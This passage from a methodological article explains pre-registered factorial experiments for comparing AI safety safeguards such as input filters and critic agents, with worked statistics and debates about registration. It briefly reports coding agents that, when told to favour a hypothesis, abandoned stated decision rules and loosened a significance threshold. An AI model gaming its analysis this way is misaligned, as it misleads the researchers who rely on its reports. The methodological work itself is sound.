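# Pre-registered factorial experiments for comparing AI safety tools

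## What a pre-registered factorial comparison is

A pre-registered factorial comparison is an experiment in which researchers test chosen combinations of several safety measures, repeat each combination many times, and follow a plan recorded before they collect any data. The factorial design comes from agricultural research in the 1920s and 1930s, and the practice of publicly recording the plan comes from medicine. Artificial intelligence researchers have only recently adopted both. They help a developer who could install several safeguards learn which ones lower the rate of harmful behaviour, by how much, and whether they still help when used together.

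### Terms

A safety tool is a safeguard, deployment configuration or auditing method that an experimenter wants to compare by its effect on a safety outcome. One example is an input filter, a program (usually a small classifier) that scans each message before it reaches the main model and blocks those it scores as dangerous. Another is a critic agent, a second language model that checks each action the main model proposes, such as deleting a file or sending a payment, and can stop the action before it takes effect. Because the filter acts on the model's input and the critic on its output, a developer could install either, both or neither.

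A factor is something the experimenter varies, and its levels are the values it takes. The filter is a factor with two levels, absent and present. The main model could be another factor, with one level for each model tested. A run is a single execution of the system, and a cell is one combination of levels together with all the runs under it. The classic definition comes from *The design and analysis of factorial experiments* (Yates, 1937), which describes factorial experiments as including all combinations of several sets of treatments, and so showing both the response to each factor and how that response changes with the levels of the others.

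Two runs in the same cell rarely give the same result, because language models choose their words partly at random. A seed is the number that starts a random process. Depending on the study, a new seed may produce a new training run, a new sampled response or a new simulated environment. Sampling twenty times from one trained model measures how much its responses vary, but not how much the result would vary if the developer trained the model again.

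An estimand is the exact quantity a study sets out to estimate. *Estimands for factorial trials* (Kahan, Morris and colleagues, 2022) follows guidance for drug trials in giving it five parts. In a test of the filter, these would be the population (the models and tasks of interest), the treatments being compared (filter or no filter), the outcome measure (the unsafe action), the summary that compares the outcomes (a difference in percentage points), and a rule for handling events after the start that disturb the measurement (such as a run that crashes halfway).

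To pre-register an experiment, the experimenters deposit a time-stamped record of their hypotheses, design and planned analysis before they collect the data. For the filter and the critic, they would specify the exact version of each tool and the threshold at which the filter blocks a message. They would also specify the tasks, what counts as an unsafe action, the number of seeds and the statistical comparisons. Analyses that test the registered hypotheses are called confirmatory, and those that look for new hypotheses in the data are called exploratory. Any difference between the registered plan and what the experimenters did is a deviation.

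*Safety Under Scaffolding* (Gringras, 2026), a recent preprint, is an example of such a study in AI safety. It crossed six models with four safety benchmarks and four deployment configurations, giving 96 cells. One configuration sent each question directly to the model. The other three used scaffolds, meaning code and prompts around a model that turn single responses into a multi-step process. The study included 60,112 scored evaluations, an average of about 626 per cell.

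Gringras registered the plan on the Open Science Framework, a public archive for research plans and data, and readers can follow later changes to the study only because that record exists. After registering the plan, Gringras realised that one set of questions did not test a safety property. In an addendum, Gringras added a benchmark of sycophancy, the tendency of a model to tell users what they want to hear, and kept the original questions as a control. Gringras also fixed the design of a later experiment on question format before collecting the data, but the preprint labels that experiment exploratory because the main results had prompted it.

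### Origins

The idea of testing every combination of treatments is older than the statistics it relies on. *Complex Experiments* (Yates, 1935) describes two fertiliser trials with opposite designs from the mid-nineteenth century at Rothamsted, an agricultural research station north of London. On the Broadbalk wheat field, the estimated effect of each mineral salt depended mostly on the difference between two plots. On the Hoosfield barley field, in 1852, the planners ran strips of mineral fertiliser along the field and strips of nitrogen across them, so that the field included every combination and almost all of it contributed to each comparison.

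But Hoosfield had a serious weakness. Each form of nitrogen occupied only one strip, so if the soil improved from one side of the field to the other, nitrogen would have seemed to work even if it did nothing. Once agronomists understood how large such soil differences were, they repeated each treatment on several plots. Because this took more plots, they asked only a few simple questions.

Ronald Fisher came to Rothamsted as its statistician in 1919. According to *Fisher's ideas and the design of field experiments in agronomy* (Piepho, 2026), he and Mackenzie published the first analysis of variance of a field experiment in 1923. It was a table that split the variation in yield into parts due to each factor, their interaction and error. Fisher's 1925 textbook set out replication, blocking (comparing treatments within patches of similar soil) and randomisation (letting chance decide which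 plot receives which treatment). Fisher's argument for randomisation was that the differences between plots then give a valid estimate of error. Piepho and colleagues have checked this on old yield data from a wheat field where every plot had the same treatment. The usual formulas gave correct standard errors for imaginary randomised experiments laid over the field, but not for a systematic arrangement.

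The argument for varying many factors at once began as a reply to Fisher's director, Sir John Russell, who in 1926 advised readers of the Ministry of Agriculture's journal that "only one question should be asked at a time". Fisher (1926), in *The arrangement of field experiments*, answered in the same journal that this view was "wholly mistaken", since the response to one treatment often depends on another and a large, complex experiment is more efficient than a simple one. Speed (1990), in *Introduction to "The Arrangement of Field Experiments"*, observes that no experiment had yet been successfully designed and analysed on these principles. The principles still spread quickly, and many national agricultural organisations were using them by 1935, when Fisher's *The Design of Experiments* appeared.

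In that same year Yates proposed the name "factorial design", after Fisher, for what Rothamsted had called complex experimentation. His paper illustrates the case for it with an imagined dispute between two researchers. One tests fertilisers on a single variety of a crop, and the other tests varieties at a single level of fertiliser. After three years the second announces a better variety, and the first has no experimental proof that the fertiliser results apply to it. The first can reply that the variety trials used a dose of fertiliser that nobody will recommend. They could have avoided the dispute by testing the varieties and fertiliser levels in combination in one experiment. Similarly, if a team tests an input filter on a system without a critic and another team then adds one, the first team has no experimental proof that its results apply to the new system.

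Registration developed separately and later. The United States opened ClinicalTrials.gov, a public register of medical trials, in 2000, and in 2004 leading medical editors announced that their journals would require researchers to register a trial before enrolling patients. The aim was to stop trials with unwelcome results from disappearing and researchers from changing the main outcome after seeing the data. Psychologists took up the practice in the 2010s, when well-known findings failed to replicate. Gringras borrows from both fields and describes pre-registration as "virtually non-existent in AI safety evaluation".

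### An invented example

Suppose a developer tests an AI agent with and without an input filter, and with and without a critic. This gives four combinations, or cells, with 20 runs in each. In every run the agent works through the same tasks under a new seed, which in this example gives new sampled responses from the same trained model. The result of a run is the percentage of tasks in which the agent takes an unsafe action. The table shows the average result for each cell, using invented figures.

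| | No critic | Critic |
|---|---|---|
| **No filter** | 40% | 30% |
| **Filter** | 25% | 20% |

A simple effect is the effect of one factor at one fixed combination of the others. The filter has two of them:

- without the critic: 25 − 40 = −15 points
- with the critic: 20 − 30 = −10 points

A factor's main effect is its effect averaged over the levels of the other factors. The filter's main effect is (−15 − 10) / 2 = −12.5 points. The critic lowers the rate by 10 points without the filter (from 40% to 30%) and by 5 points with it (from 25% to 20%), so its main effect is −7.5 points.

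The interaction is the amount by which the effect of one factor changes with the level of another. It is a difference of differences:

(20 − 30) − (25 − 40) = −10 + 15 = +5 points

Starting from the critic gives the same number, since −5 − (−10) is also +5. The positive sign means that the two tools together prevent less than the sum of what each prevents alone. If their effects added up, the rate with both tools would be 40 − 15 − 10 = 15%, but in the table it is 20%. One possible reason is that some of the unsafe actions the critic would stop begin with messages that the filter has already blocked.

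Yates divided this difference by two, which would make the interaction here +2.5. Both conventions are in use, so anyone comparing published interactions has to check which one each paper follows. The figures below use the full difference of +5.

The size of an interaction also depends on the scale. The filter alone cuts the unsafe rate to 62.5% of its starting value, and the critic alone cuts it to 75%. If these effects multiplied, the two tools together would give 40 × 0.625 × 0.75 = 18.75%. That is close to the 20% in the table, so most of the interaction disappears on a multiplicative scale. Yates wrote that statisticians impose the additive rule provisionally, for convenience, and that it is not contained in the data. A registered plan therefore has to name the scale, or the experimenters can choose afterwards whether to report an interaction.

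### Which effect the developer wants

"The effect of the filter" could mean several quantities. Kahan and colleagues show that in a factorial trial the effect of treatment A has no definite meaning until the researcher says what happens to treatment B. They define four estimands. The table below applies them to the invented example and adds the main effect.

| What the developer wants to know | Calculation | Effect |
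|---|---|---|
| What the filter adds to a system without a critic | 25 − 40 | −15 |
| What the filter adds to a system that already has a critic | 20 − 30 | −10 |
| What the filter adds across deployments, if 30% of them have a critic | 0.7 × (−15) + 0.3 × (−10) | −13.5 |
| What both tools achieve together | 20 − 40 | −20 |
| Main effect of the filter | average of −15 and −10 | −12.5 |

The third row assumes that whether deployers use a critic doesn't depend on whether they have the filter. If people tend to drop the critic once they have a filter, the calculation no longer holds. The main effect is similar to the third row, but it gives equal weight to the cases with and without a critic, because the experiment had equal numbers of runs of each. It therefore reflects a mix in which half of all deployments have a critic, which may not be the mix the developer cares about.

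In medicine, the *Consensus Statement for Protocols of Factorial Randomized Trials*, an extension of the SPIRIT standard for trial protocols, recommends specifying the estimand for each comparison. The later *Guidance for protocol content and reporting of factorial randomised trials* says that trialists often compare everyone who received A with everyone who did not, for efficiency, when they are really interested in A alone.

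### Why the design is efficient

The invented experiment uses 80 runs. To estimate the main effect of the filter, the developer compares the 40 runs that had it with the 40 that did not. To estimate the main effect of the critic, the developer regroups the same 80 runs by whether they had the critic, and again compares 40 with 40. Every run counts in both comparisons, just as each plot in Yates's field trials was "used twice over".

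Now suppose the developer tests the tools separately, with one control group for both comparisons. Comparing 40 runs against 40 for each tool takes 120 runs: 40 with no tool, 40 with the filter and 40 with the critic. Enlarging the control group and shrinking the other two saves only three runs. Using a separate control group for each tool raises the total to 160. None of these designs includes runs with both tools on, so they cannot estimate the interaction.

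The advantage grows with the number of factors. With three tools, a full factorial of 80 runs has eight cells of ten runs each, and each main effect still compares 40 runs with 40 others. Separate tests with a shared control group would need 160 runs. But the number of cells doubles with each added two-level factor, which eventually limits how many factors an experimenter can cross.

### How precise the estimates are

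Suppose single runs within each cell have a standard deviation of 10 percentage points across seeds. The variance of one run is then 10² = 100, and the variance of an average over n independent runs is 100/n. The variance of the difference between two such averages is the sum of their variances. The standard error, which is the typical size of the random error in an estimate, is the square root of the summed variance.

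A main effect is the difference between two averages of 40 runs:

√(100/40 + 100/40) = √5 ≈ 2.2 points

This uses the variation within cells as the error, so the error doesn't include the difference that the other tool makes. Kahan and colleagues recommend the corresponding adjustment in trials, because leaving a second treatment that affects the outcome out of the analysis makes the estimate of the first treatment's effect less precise.

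A simple effect is the difference between two cells of 20 runs:

√(100/20 + 100/20) = √10 ≈ 3.2 points

The interaction combines all four cells, each with a variance of 5:

√(5 + 5 + 5 + 5) = √20 ≈ 4.5 points

The experiment measures the filter's main effect of −12.5 points very clearly, at 5.6 times its standard error, and the critic's −7.5 points well enough, at 3.4 times. The interaction of +5 points is only 1.1 times its standard error, so it could easily arise by chance if the true interaction were zero. Halving the interaction, as Yates does, also halves its standard error, so the ratio stays the same. These standard errors cover only the variation between seeds, but a different model or set of tasks might shift all four cells. Speed makes a similar criticism of Fisher's field trials, where the error between plots was often far smaller than the variation between years or places.

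Whether pooling the runs improves the estimate depends on the size of the interaction. If the developer wants the effect of the filter in a system without a critic, the true value in the example is −15 points, and the main effect is off by 2.5 points however many seeds the developer adds. Comparing the two cells without a critic removes this bias but uses only half the runs. With 80 runs in total, the root-mean-square error, which combines bias and chance, is √(2.5² + 5) ≈ 3.4 points for the main effect and 3.2 points for the direct comparison, so pooling doesn't help here. It would give the smaller error if the interaction were below about 4.5 points. Kahan and colleagues advise trialists who rely on the pooled comparison to examine the interaction and to repeat the analysis with the groups kept separate.

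That check is weak unless the experiment is large. The standard error of the interaction is twice that of a main effect, and standard errors shrink only with the square root of the number of runs. The developer therefore needs four times as many runs, or 320, to measure the interaction as precisely as the 80-run experiment measures a main effect. An interaction smaller than the main effect takes even more runs to detect. For the 5-point interaction to stand out as clearly as the filter's 12.5-point effect does in 80 runs, the developer would need 2,000.

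Yates's own data show the same problem. In an experiment on peas with six plots for each combination, nitrogen raised the total yield by 47.8 pounds on plots without potash but by only 19.6 pounds on plots with it. The difference of 28.2 pounds is larger than the main effect of potash, a loss of 23.9 pounds. Yet both main effects passed Yates's significance test and the interaction did not. Yates recommended the average effects as the best available estimates but allowed that an interaction might exist. He noted that, if it did, a researcher who tested nitrogen only on plots with potash would have dismissed nitrogen's effect as trivial.

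Researchers disagree about how to use such experiments on AI systems. Some hold that experimenters should fix the design and analysis before the first run, while others think open exploration works better when nobody yet knows which factors matter. A third view is that developers must judge each deployed configuration separately, because an average over cells can hide what happens in the configuration they use. Gringras holds this view and also supports pre-registration.

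## The case for fixing the design before the runs

The main argument for fixing the design in advance comes from psychology, where honest researchers made choices after seeing their data and published results that others could not repeat. Readers could not tell from the papers which results those were.

### Undisclosed flexibility in psychology

Simmons, Nelson and Simonsohn (2011) demonstrated the problem in *False-Positive Psychology* by setting out to show a falsehood, that a song can change a listener's age. In their first account of the experiment, 20 undergraduates listened to either "When I'm Sixty-Four" by the Beatles or an instrumental track, then gave their birth date and their father's age. After adjustment for father's age, the students who had heard the Beatles were nearly a year and a half younger than the others, with a p-value of 0.040. The p-value is how often chance alone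 would produce a difference at least that large, and researchers conventionally call a result significant when it is below 0.05.

Every statement in that account was true, but Simmons and colleagues then printed a fuller one. They had tested 34 students, including a third group that listened to a children's song. They had checked the results after every session of about ten students, with no rule for when to stop. They had also asked about ten other questions, including the students' political orientation and the square root of 100. Without the adjustment for father's age, the difference shrank to 0.9 years and the p-value rose to 0.33.

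They also simulated 15,000 experiments in which the treatment did nothing. A researcher who fixes one analysis in advance will get a significant result in 5% of such experiments. A researcher who can choose between two outcome measures, add ten more observations per group, control for gender and drop one of three conditions will find at least one significant result in 61%.

Running only one test does not make its p-value valid if the researcher chose the test after seeing the data. Gelman and Loken (2013), in *The garden of forking paths*, imagine a study of whether Democrats and Republicans do differently on a mathematics test when its questions are about health care or the military. If the effect appears only among men, the researcher can say that men are more ideological, and if it appears only among women, that women are more sensitive to context. Either way, the researcher runs the one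 test that fits the pattern and has no sense of having searched. But a p-value depends on what the researcher would have done with other data, and with other data this researcher would have run a different test.

Gelman and Loken write a fixed analysis as T(y; φ), where y is the data and φ is all the choices about exclusions, control variables and which effect to test. The imagined researcher instead computes T(y; φ(y)), because the choices depend on the data. They give a real example from two studies of the menstrual cycle that the same journal published in the same year. One team reported a main effect on the colour of women's clothes, and the other reported an interaction, in which the cycle affected the votes of single and married women differently. The teams used different exclusion rules and compared different days, and neither had registered its choices.

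A factorial experiment gives researchers many results to choose from. With only a filter and a critic, a developer can report two main effects, four simple effects, the interaction, or the effect of both tools together. Each of these eight quantities has an additive and a multiplicative version. The developer can also say that the tools overlap if the filter helps only without the critic, or that they complement each other if it helps only with the critic.

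In 2011 Simmons and colleagues asked researchers to disclose all their measures, conditions and exclusions, to decide before they began when they would stop collecting data, and to collect at least 20 observations per cell or justify a smaller number. They did not ask for a registered plan. Simmons, Nelson and Simonsohn (2018) later favoured pre-registration because readers can check it. They added that it also protects researchers, because nobody can call an unusual analysis suspicious if it was in the plan. Psychologists who register their studies report smaller effects and more null results than those who don't. That fits the case for pre-registration, although people who register may also differ in the questions they study and the care they take.

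### Cheap reruns and many choices

*Preregistration for Experiments with AI Agents* (Vaccaro, 2026) applies this argument to language models. It is a position paper, meaning that it argues for a practice, and was published in the peer-reviewed proceedings of the International Conference on Machine Learning. Vaccaro compares kinds of research by how much time and money another run takes and how many defensible choices researchers have. Psychologists have many choices, but having to recruit and pay participants limits how many versions of an experiment they can try. Researchers who run standard machine-learning benchmarks can repeat them cheaply, but the fixed questions and metrics leave them fewer choices. Researchers who experiment on AI agents still have many choices, and another run takes seconds and costs cents.

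The researcher selects a model and version, words the prompt, and sets the temperature, which controls how random the responses are. The researcher also decides how to handle failed calls and refusals, how a program extracts the answer from a response, and which metric to use. Twelve wordings, three models, four temperatures, three rules for refusals and three metrics give 12 × 3 × 4 × 3 × 3 = 1,296 versions of one experiment. AI coding agents can now do much of the work of searching through such versions, and Shin (2026) warns in *An Auditable AI Agent Loop for Empirical Economics* that they expand the researcher's hidden choices as they speed up the search.

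Few of the abandoned versions appear in the published paper. Vaccaro therefore argues that registration still matters when experiments are cheap, because the plan has to restrain researchers as cost used to. She also thinks publishing the code is not enough, because it lets other people rerun the final version but doesn't show them the prompts and models that the researcher tried first.

To show how much the choices matter, she tested language models for anchoring, the tendency of people to let a number they have just seen pull their estimate towards it. She crossed nine models from three families with:

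- three system prompts (a human-like persona, an incentive, or none)
- three distances between the anchor and a plausible answer
- three ways of presenting the anchor
- five questions
- two rules for outliers

This gave 2,430 specifications. For each, she computed an index that is near zero when the anchor has no effect and positive when it pulls the estimate closer. Human studies typically find values between 0.3 and 0.6. Her results ranged from strongly negative, where the estimates moved away from the anchor, to above 1.0. Plotted in order, these results form a specification curve, which shows the results of one question under many defensible analyses.

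A researcher could take three models from different families out of this set, report that all three show human-like anchoring, and present the agreement as a robustness check. There are 84 ways to choose three models from nine, and the other choices allow 270 combinations, so the set contains 84 × 270 = 22,680 possible three-model reports. Suppose there is no real effect, but each model independently has a one-in-five chance of seeming to show one. If the researcher names three models beforehand, the chance that all three seem to show the effect is 0.2³, or 0.8%. The chance of finding at least three that do is about 26% if the researcher runs all nine, even with only one prompt.

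The simulation shows how wide the range of results is, but not how often researchers exploit it, and Vaccaro calls it illustrative. Some of the spread may reflect real differences, since anchoring could easily depend on the question or on how far away the anchor is. In a factorial experiment, the researcher would include these as factors and estimate their interactions. Vaccaro's argument holds as long as someone who reports only a small part of the table could reach almost any conclusion.

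### What the plan has to fix

Vaccaro proposes a template for registering experiments on AI agents. She wrote it for behavioural studies, so a factorial comparison of safety tools needs additions to it, mainly the contrast between cells and the scale for measuring that contrast.

The plan begins with the hypotheses, each of which should have a direction and a smallest effect of interest. Stating the direction in advance stops the developer from claiming to have expected whichever result appears. Setting the smallest effect stops them from calling a trivial improvement a success or treating a noisy null result as proof that a tool does nothing. *Task Format as a Factor in Adaptation* (2026), a preprint that compares two ways of training a model to classify prompts as safe or unsafe, fixed an equivalence margin of ±2 percentage points before any run. It also helps to say in advance what would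 count as a failed experiment. The preprint *What Does a Harness Repair?* (2026) includes a written expectation that the study's premise might fail, in which case it would report "premise not met" as a result.

The developer then lists the factor levels, which are every model, tool and task set in the experiment, and promises to report all of them. This rules out dropping a model on which the filter did badly. In the 2011 simulations, freedom to leave out one of three conditions raised the false-positive rate from 5% to 12.6%. The list also includes the filter's blocking threshold, because the developer could otherwise adjust it until the filter looked good.

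Model names are too vague for a plan. Vaccaro asks for the exact version, and for the access date if the model runs on a provider's servers, because providers can change a model without changing its name. For a model with public weights, she asks for the hash of the weights file and any compression used. The template also requires the full text of every prompt, since small changes in wording or format can change behaviour. Fixing these details prevents the developer from switching versions or rewriting the critic's instructions after the first results. Limits on tokens, time and tool calls also need to be fixed, because giving a critic more room to reason may by itself improve its results.

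The plan specifies how many seeds the developer will use, so they can't replace runs that came out badly. It also specifies the kind of seed, so they can't describe 20 sampled responses from one model as 20 separately trained models.

Many safety studies use a judge, a language model that reads and scores each response or log. The plan specifies the judge's version, its prompt, and what happens when the judge refuses or two judges disagree. Otherwise the developer could try several judges and keep the one that finds the fewest unsafe actions in the protected cells.

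The plan needs a rule for refusals and failed calls. A developer can exclude a refusal, retry it, count it as safe or put it in a separate category, and each choice can change the ranking of the tools. If refusals count as safe, a filter that blocks everything gets a perfect safety score, so the plan also needs a second outcome, such as the share of harmless tasks that the agent completes.

The primary contrast specifies which cells the developer will subtract from which, and on what scale. Fixing it before the runs prevents the developer from later switching from the main effect to a more flattering simple effect, or from percentage points to ratios.

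The developer then writes a decision rule, which sets out what they will conclude from each possible result. *AI Coding Agents in Social Science* (2026), a preprint, shows why an estimate is not enough. The researchers told coding agents to choose, among defensible analyses, the result closest to a hypothesis. This changed the agents' verdicts but hardly changed their estimates. Without the instruction, one agent quoted a pre-stated rule in 10 of 20 conclusions. With it, the agent did so in only 2 of 20, and in one run it loosened its threshold to accommodate a p-value of 0.10.

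The plan also needs a multiplicity rule, which specifies how the developer will adjust for running several tests. An experiment with two tools has three nearly independent tests, for the two main effects and the interaction. If nothing has any effect, the chance of at least one significant result is 1 − 0.95³, or 14%. With three tools, there are seven tests and the chance rises to 30%. The rule prevents the developer from presenting the one significant result as if it came from the only test.

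A stopping rule is especially important when runs are cheap. Simmons and colleagues simulated a researcher who starts with 10 observations per group, tests for significance after each additional one, and stops at the first significant result or at 50 observations per group. When there is no real effect, this researcher still gets a significant result 22% of the time. A plan can still allow changes if it states the rule for making them. In Vaccaro's example, a researcher commits to lengthening the context by 500 tokens if accuracy in the pilot falls below 20%.

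The last entry is the pilot history, which records how many prompts and models the developer tried and whether the results shaped the hypotheses. Vaccaro does not regard trying fifteen prompts as misconduct, but readers need to know if the developer kept the fifteenth because it gave the expected answer. The entry also prevents the developer from calling the registered prompt a first attempt.

### A sample plan

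Gelman and Loken suggest that researchers who can easily collect new data should pair each exploratory study with a registered replication. They describe one team that found a large, significant effect and repeated the experiment with a new sample before publishing. The team estimated that the second study had a better than 99% chance of succeeding, but it failed with a p-value of 0.59.

Suppose the developer from the filter and critic example treats the 80 runs as exploratory. The critic is already in use, so the developer wants to know whether the filter is worth adding to it. A short plan for the second experiment could look like this, with invented details:

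| Item | Commitment |
|---|---|
| Hypothesis | With the critic on, the filter lowers the rate of unsafe actions. The smallest fall worth having is 5 points. |
| Factors and levels | Filter off or on (threshold 0.8); critic off or on. We report all four cells. |
| Models, prompts and tasks | Attached file with exact versions, full prompts, temperature, token limits and 100 new tasks. |
| Seeds | 64 runs per cell, 256 in total. Each seed gives new sampled responses from the same trained model. |
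| Outcome and judge | Percentage of tasks with an unsafe action. The judge's version and prompt are in the attached file, and it sees only the actions the agent carried out. |
| Refusals and failed calls | A refusal or a blocked message counts as safe. We retry a failed call twice, then mark the task as missing. We repeat the analysis with all missing tasks safe, then all unsafe. |
| Primary contrast | Rate with both tools minus rate with the critic alone, in percentage points. |
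| Decision rule | The first that applies: 90% interval inside −5 to +5, too small to matter; 95% interval below zero, the filter helps; 95% interval above zero, the filter does harm; otherwise, undecided. |
| Secondary tests | Interaction, main effect of the critic, and the filter's effect on completed harmless tasks when the critic is on, with Holm's correction for three tests. Everything else is exploratory. |
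| Stopping | Nobody compares the cells until all 256 runs have finished. |
| Pilot history | 80 earlier runs on other tasks, which suggested the hypothesis. We tried five thresholds. |

Holm's correction compares the smallest of the three p-values with 0.05/3, the next with 0.05/2 and the last with 0.05, and stops at the first p-value above its threshold. The decision rule uses a 90% interval, which is the usual way to run an equivalence test at the 5% level.

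In writing the plan, the developer also learns that 20 runs per cell are too few. If single runs again have a standard deviation of 10 points, an experiment of that size would detect a true 5-point effect only about one time in three. With 64 runs per cell, the standard error of the primary contrast is √(100/64 + 100/64) ≈ 1.8 points, and the chance of detection rises to about 80%. The interaction has a standard error of 2.5 points, so a 5-point interaction has only about an even chance of reaching significance, even before Holm's correction. This is a good reason to make the interaction secondary.

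### Time stamps and file hashes

A plan is useful as evidence only if readers can tell that nobody changed it later. Many AI researchers use a hash, a short string that a program computes from a file. SHA-256, the usual method, produces 64 hexadecimal digits for a file of any length. Changing even one comma in the plan changes the hash, and nobody knows a practical way to construct another file with the same hash. A researcher can publish the hash first and the plan later, and readers can recompute the hash to check that it matches. *Testing Frontier Large Language Models' Physics Literacy in Parallel Physical Worlds* (2026) gives readers instructions for doing so. In *Task Format as a Factor in Adaptation*, two of the frozen plans still begin with the words "Draft, not frozen", because removing them would have changed the hash.

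A hash has no date in it. *ContextEcho* (2026), a preprint on how AI models' personas drift during long coding sessions, includes hashes for 15 planning documents. It notes that the hashes show only that the documents are intact, and that the evidence for the order of events is the dates written at the top of the files. Dates in the researchers' own repository are not much stronger evidence, because Git, which many researchers use to store successive versions of files, takes its dates from the user's computer, and the user can change them. *What Does a Harness Repair?* reports that its third plan was frozen at 09:16:03 UTC on 26 October 2026, but acknowledges that only the researchers' own private repository holds that time.

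Sometimes researchers have a good reason to keep the development history private. For *Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?* (2026), the researchers hashed their 900 questions before they queried any model, and amended the legal ones three days later. They then released the files without this history because it contained all the questions, and future models might train on them. Readers can see the hashes and the stated dates but cannot follow the changes.

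An outside registry gives the plan a date that others can verify. On AsPredicted, which Simmons and colleagues launched in 2015, researchers answer eight short questions and receive a time-stamped page with a link that confirms the page is genuine. They can keep it private until publication.

Even a date from an outside registry shows only that the plan existed by then, not that the researcher had made no earlier runs. Someone could finish an experiment, register a plan that matches it and run everything again, or register several plans and reveal only the one that worked. Repeating a psychology experiment means recruiting and paying participants again, but repeating one on a language model might take an afternoon. Simmons and colleagues claimed too much, at least for experiments this quick to repeat, when they wrote that registration lets researchers prove "irrefutably" that they did not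 search for their result. Vaccaro asks researchers to attest that data collection has not begun, disclose their pilots and share raw outputs. She accepts that a dishonest researcher can still lie, but expects the record to make lying riskier.

*Mitigating LLM-based p-Hacking by Preregistering for the Next LLM* (2026) proposes a more direct remedy. The researcher registers a plan and then runs it on the first eligible model released afterwards, which outsiders could not have tried in advance. The preprint evaluates this by considering a hypothetical opportunist who adjusts a prompt on existing models until it supports a claim that is false by construction, and checking whether the prompt still supports the claim on the new model. The remedy is less useful to a developer who has to choose safeguards for a model already in service, or who could test the new model before its release.

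### Earlier proposals

The case for preregistration in language research predates the current work on agents. van Miltenburg, van der Lee and Krahmer (2021), in *Preregistering NLP research*, searched the main archive of papers on natural language processing (NLP) and found only four that mentioned preregistration. They drew up questions for researchers to answer before a study, with different questions for different kinds of study. For an experiment, the researcher would state the hypothesis, what varies (such as the model's architecture), the parameter settings, and how the data will be split into training and test sets. For an error analysis, the researcher would state which errors they expect and how they will choose the outputs to examine.

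Van Miltenburg and colleagues also argued for registered reports, though they knew of no NLP journal that offered them. In a registered report, a journal reviews the plan before the study and promises to publish the results whatever they are. This deals with the tendency of researchers and journals to leave null results unpublished, a problem that a hash cannot solve.

Bell and Kampman (2021) reported in *Perspectives on Machine Learning from Psychology's Reproducibility Crisis* that major machine-learning conferences had already hosted several workshops for registered studies only. They suggested that researchers state in advance which settings of a model they would search. They also wanted researchers to report results for all reasonable settings, because a registered analysis is still only one of many possible analyses. Vaccaro later combined the two ideas, proposing that researchers register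 the whole set of models, prompts and parameters, together with the rule for summarising the results.

Aaron Scher's short web post, *Quick thoughts on a database for pre-registering empirical AI safety experiments*, sketches a registry for AI safety experiments. Researchers would submit their protocols to a venue that accepts negative results and ideally guarantees publication. Others could then avoid repeating failed ideas, and automated researchers might one day use thousands of small null results to predict how AI systems will behave.

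But Scher doubted that the registry would work. A failed experiment is weak evidence unless a competent team ran it, so someone would have to review the entries, and the best reviewers might have better uses for their time. Some safety research is also private or dangerous to publish, and if the registry left out the dangerous work, a novice could use the gaps to work out where to look. Scher concluded that the registry was probably not a good idea, given its drawbacks and its chances of success. He preferred less demanding steps, such as small grants for writing up negative results and public support from respected researchers for publishing them.

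## The case against relying on a fixed plan, and how registered plans have held

Scher doubted whether anyone could run a good registry. Søgaard, Hershcovich and de Lhoneux (2023), in *A Two-Sided Discussion of Preregistration of NLP Research*, ask whether registration suits language research at all. They reply to van Miltenburg and colleagues with a dialogue in which one invented philosopher, Zeny, defends registration and another, Socart, attacks it.

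### Research without a hypothesis

Socart points out that many language researchers start without a hypothesis, wanting to understand how a model behaves or suspecting that something interesting happens when several variables combine. His example is a 2019 study of multilingual BERT, an early language model trained on many languages. The researchers found that what the model learned in one language carried over to others, even those in a different script, and that the transfer worked best between languages with similar structures. They could hardly have known beforehand which property of the languages would matter.

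Zeny answers that they could have listed the properties they meant to compare, or called the work exploratory and registered nothing. Socart then argues that if registration becomes prestigious and helps papers get accepted, supervisors will steer their students towards safe, confirmatory projects, but Zeny would welcome that.

The line between the two kinds of research is also harder to draw than in medicine. Medical trials have a clear starting point, but language researchers usually work with data that already exists. They can get a surprising result, find an old paper that predicted it, and present that prediction as the one they set out to test.

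Socart even defends a researcher who changes her hypothesis after seeing the results. In the example, Ann and Bob both expect one training technique to beat its rivals, but a rival wins on three datasets. Ann publishes the rival's success as if she had expected it, while Bob keeps looking for new datasets until his favourite wins. Ann has misdescribed her work, but her result is more useful than Bob's, and a rule tying both to their first hypothesis would tempt Ann to do what Bob did. Zeny would let Ann relabel her study as exploratory, and Søgaard and colleagues conclude that any registration system should allow this.

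These are good arguments against making everyone register, but much weaker ones against registering a test of a particular claim. A developer who doesn't yet know whether the model, the task or the wording of the critic's instructions matters most has little to put in a plan. Once the developer wants to tell customers that the filter works, though, they have a hypothesis to test, and Socart's examples give no reason to leave it unregistered.

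### Bad tests and bad faith

A plan can also commit researchers to a bad test. *Pre-registration for Predictive Modeling* (Hofman, Chatzimparmpas and colleagues, 2023) gives an example from research on how posts spread through social media. Researchers can predict whether a post will get at least ten reposts with nearly 100% accuracy, but when they use the same data to predict the number of reposts, they explain only about 35% of the variation. Few posts reach ten reposts, so a model can do very well on the first task by nearly always answering no. Someone could honestly register that task and publish an impressive number. Similarly, if an agent takes an unsafe action in 1% of tasks, a monitor that never raises an alarm is 99% accurate.

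Registration also doesn't fix a weak theory, though it makes predictions easier to check. Suppose a developer registers the prediction that a critic will reduce unsafe actions but has no account of which actions it will catch. If the prediction succeeds, the developer learns little about how the critic will do in another system. With a more specific theory, such as that the critic catches actions that contradict the user's instructions but misses errors it would make itself, the developer could predict where the critic should fail as well as where it should succeed.

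Socart's last worry is that registration depends on good faith. He imagines Hippocrates studying ten soldiers with brain injuries. Hippocrates could examine one soldier, form a hypothesis, register it and test it on the other nine. He could also examine all ten, register only the hypothesis that fits, and then test it on the same soldiers. A reader of the register can't tell which he did, so Socart expects registration to be useless against cheats and "a bottleneck for the honest few". He adds that if journals keep preferring positive results, researchers will register only the studies they are confident will succeed.

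Zeny proposes that researchers register their plans before they collect any data. Socart objects that this would allow only one registered study per dataset, and few language researchers build new datasets. Zeny thinks they should build them, because the whole field has been tuning its models to the same old tests. This reply works better for experiments on AI agents, where each run produces new data, although researchers can still make secret runs before they register.

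### Specification curves and open data

Critics of fixed plans can point to other safeguards, such as the specification curve, which Gringras also uses. It protects readers from a researcher who runs many defensible analyses and reports only the best. But it does little to reveal a fault that all the analyses share, such as an error in the scoring program, which may skew every point on the curve in the same direction. The researcher also decides which analyses count as defensible, and could do so after seeing the results.

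Releasing the complete record of each run lets other researchers rescore it, try other analyses and look for faults in the software. But a release, like published code, can leave out abandoned prompts and models, and readers still have to work out which analysis the researcher had planned.

### Held-out tests

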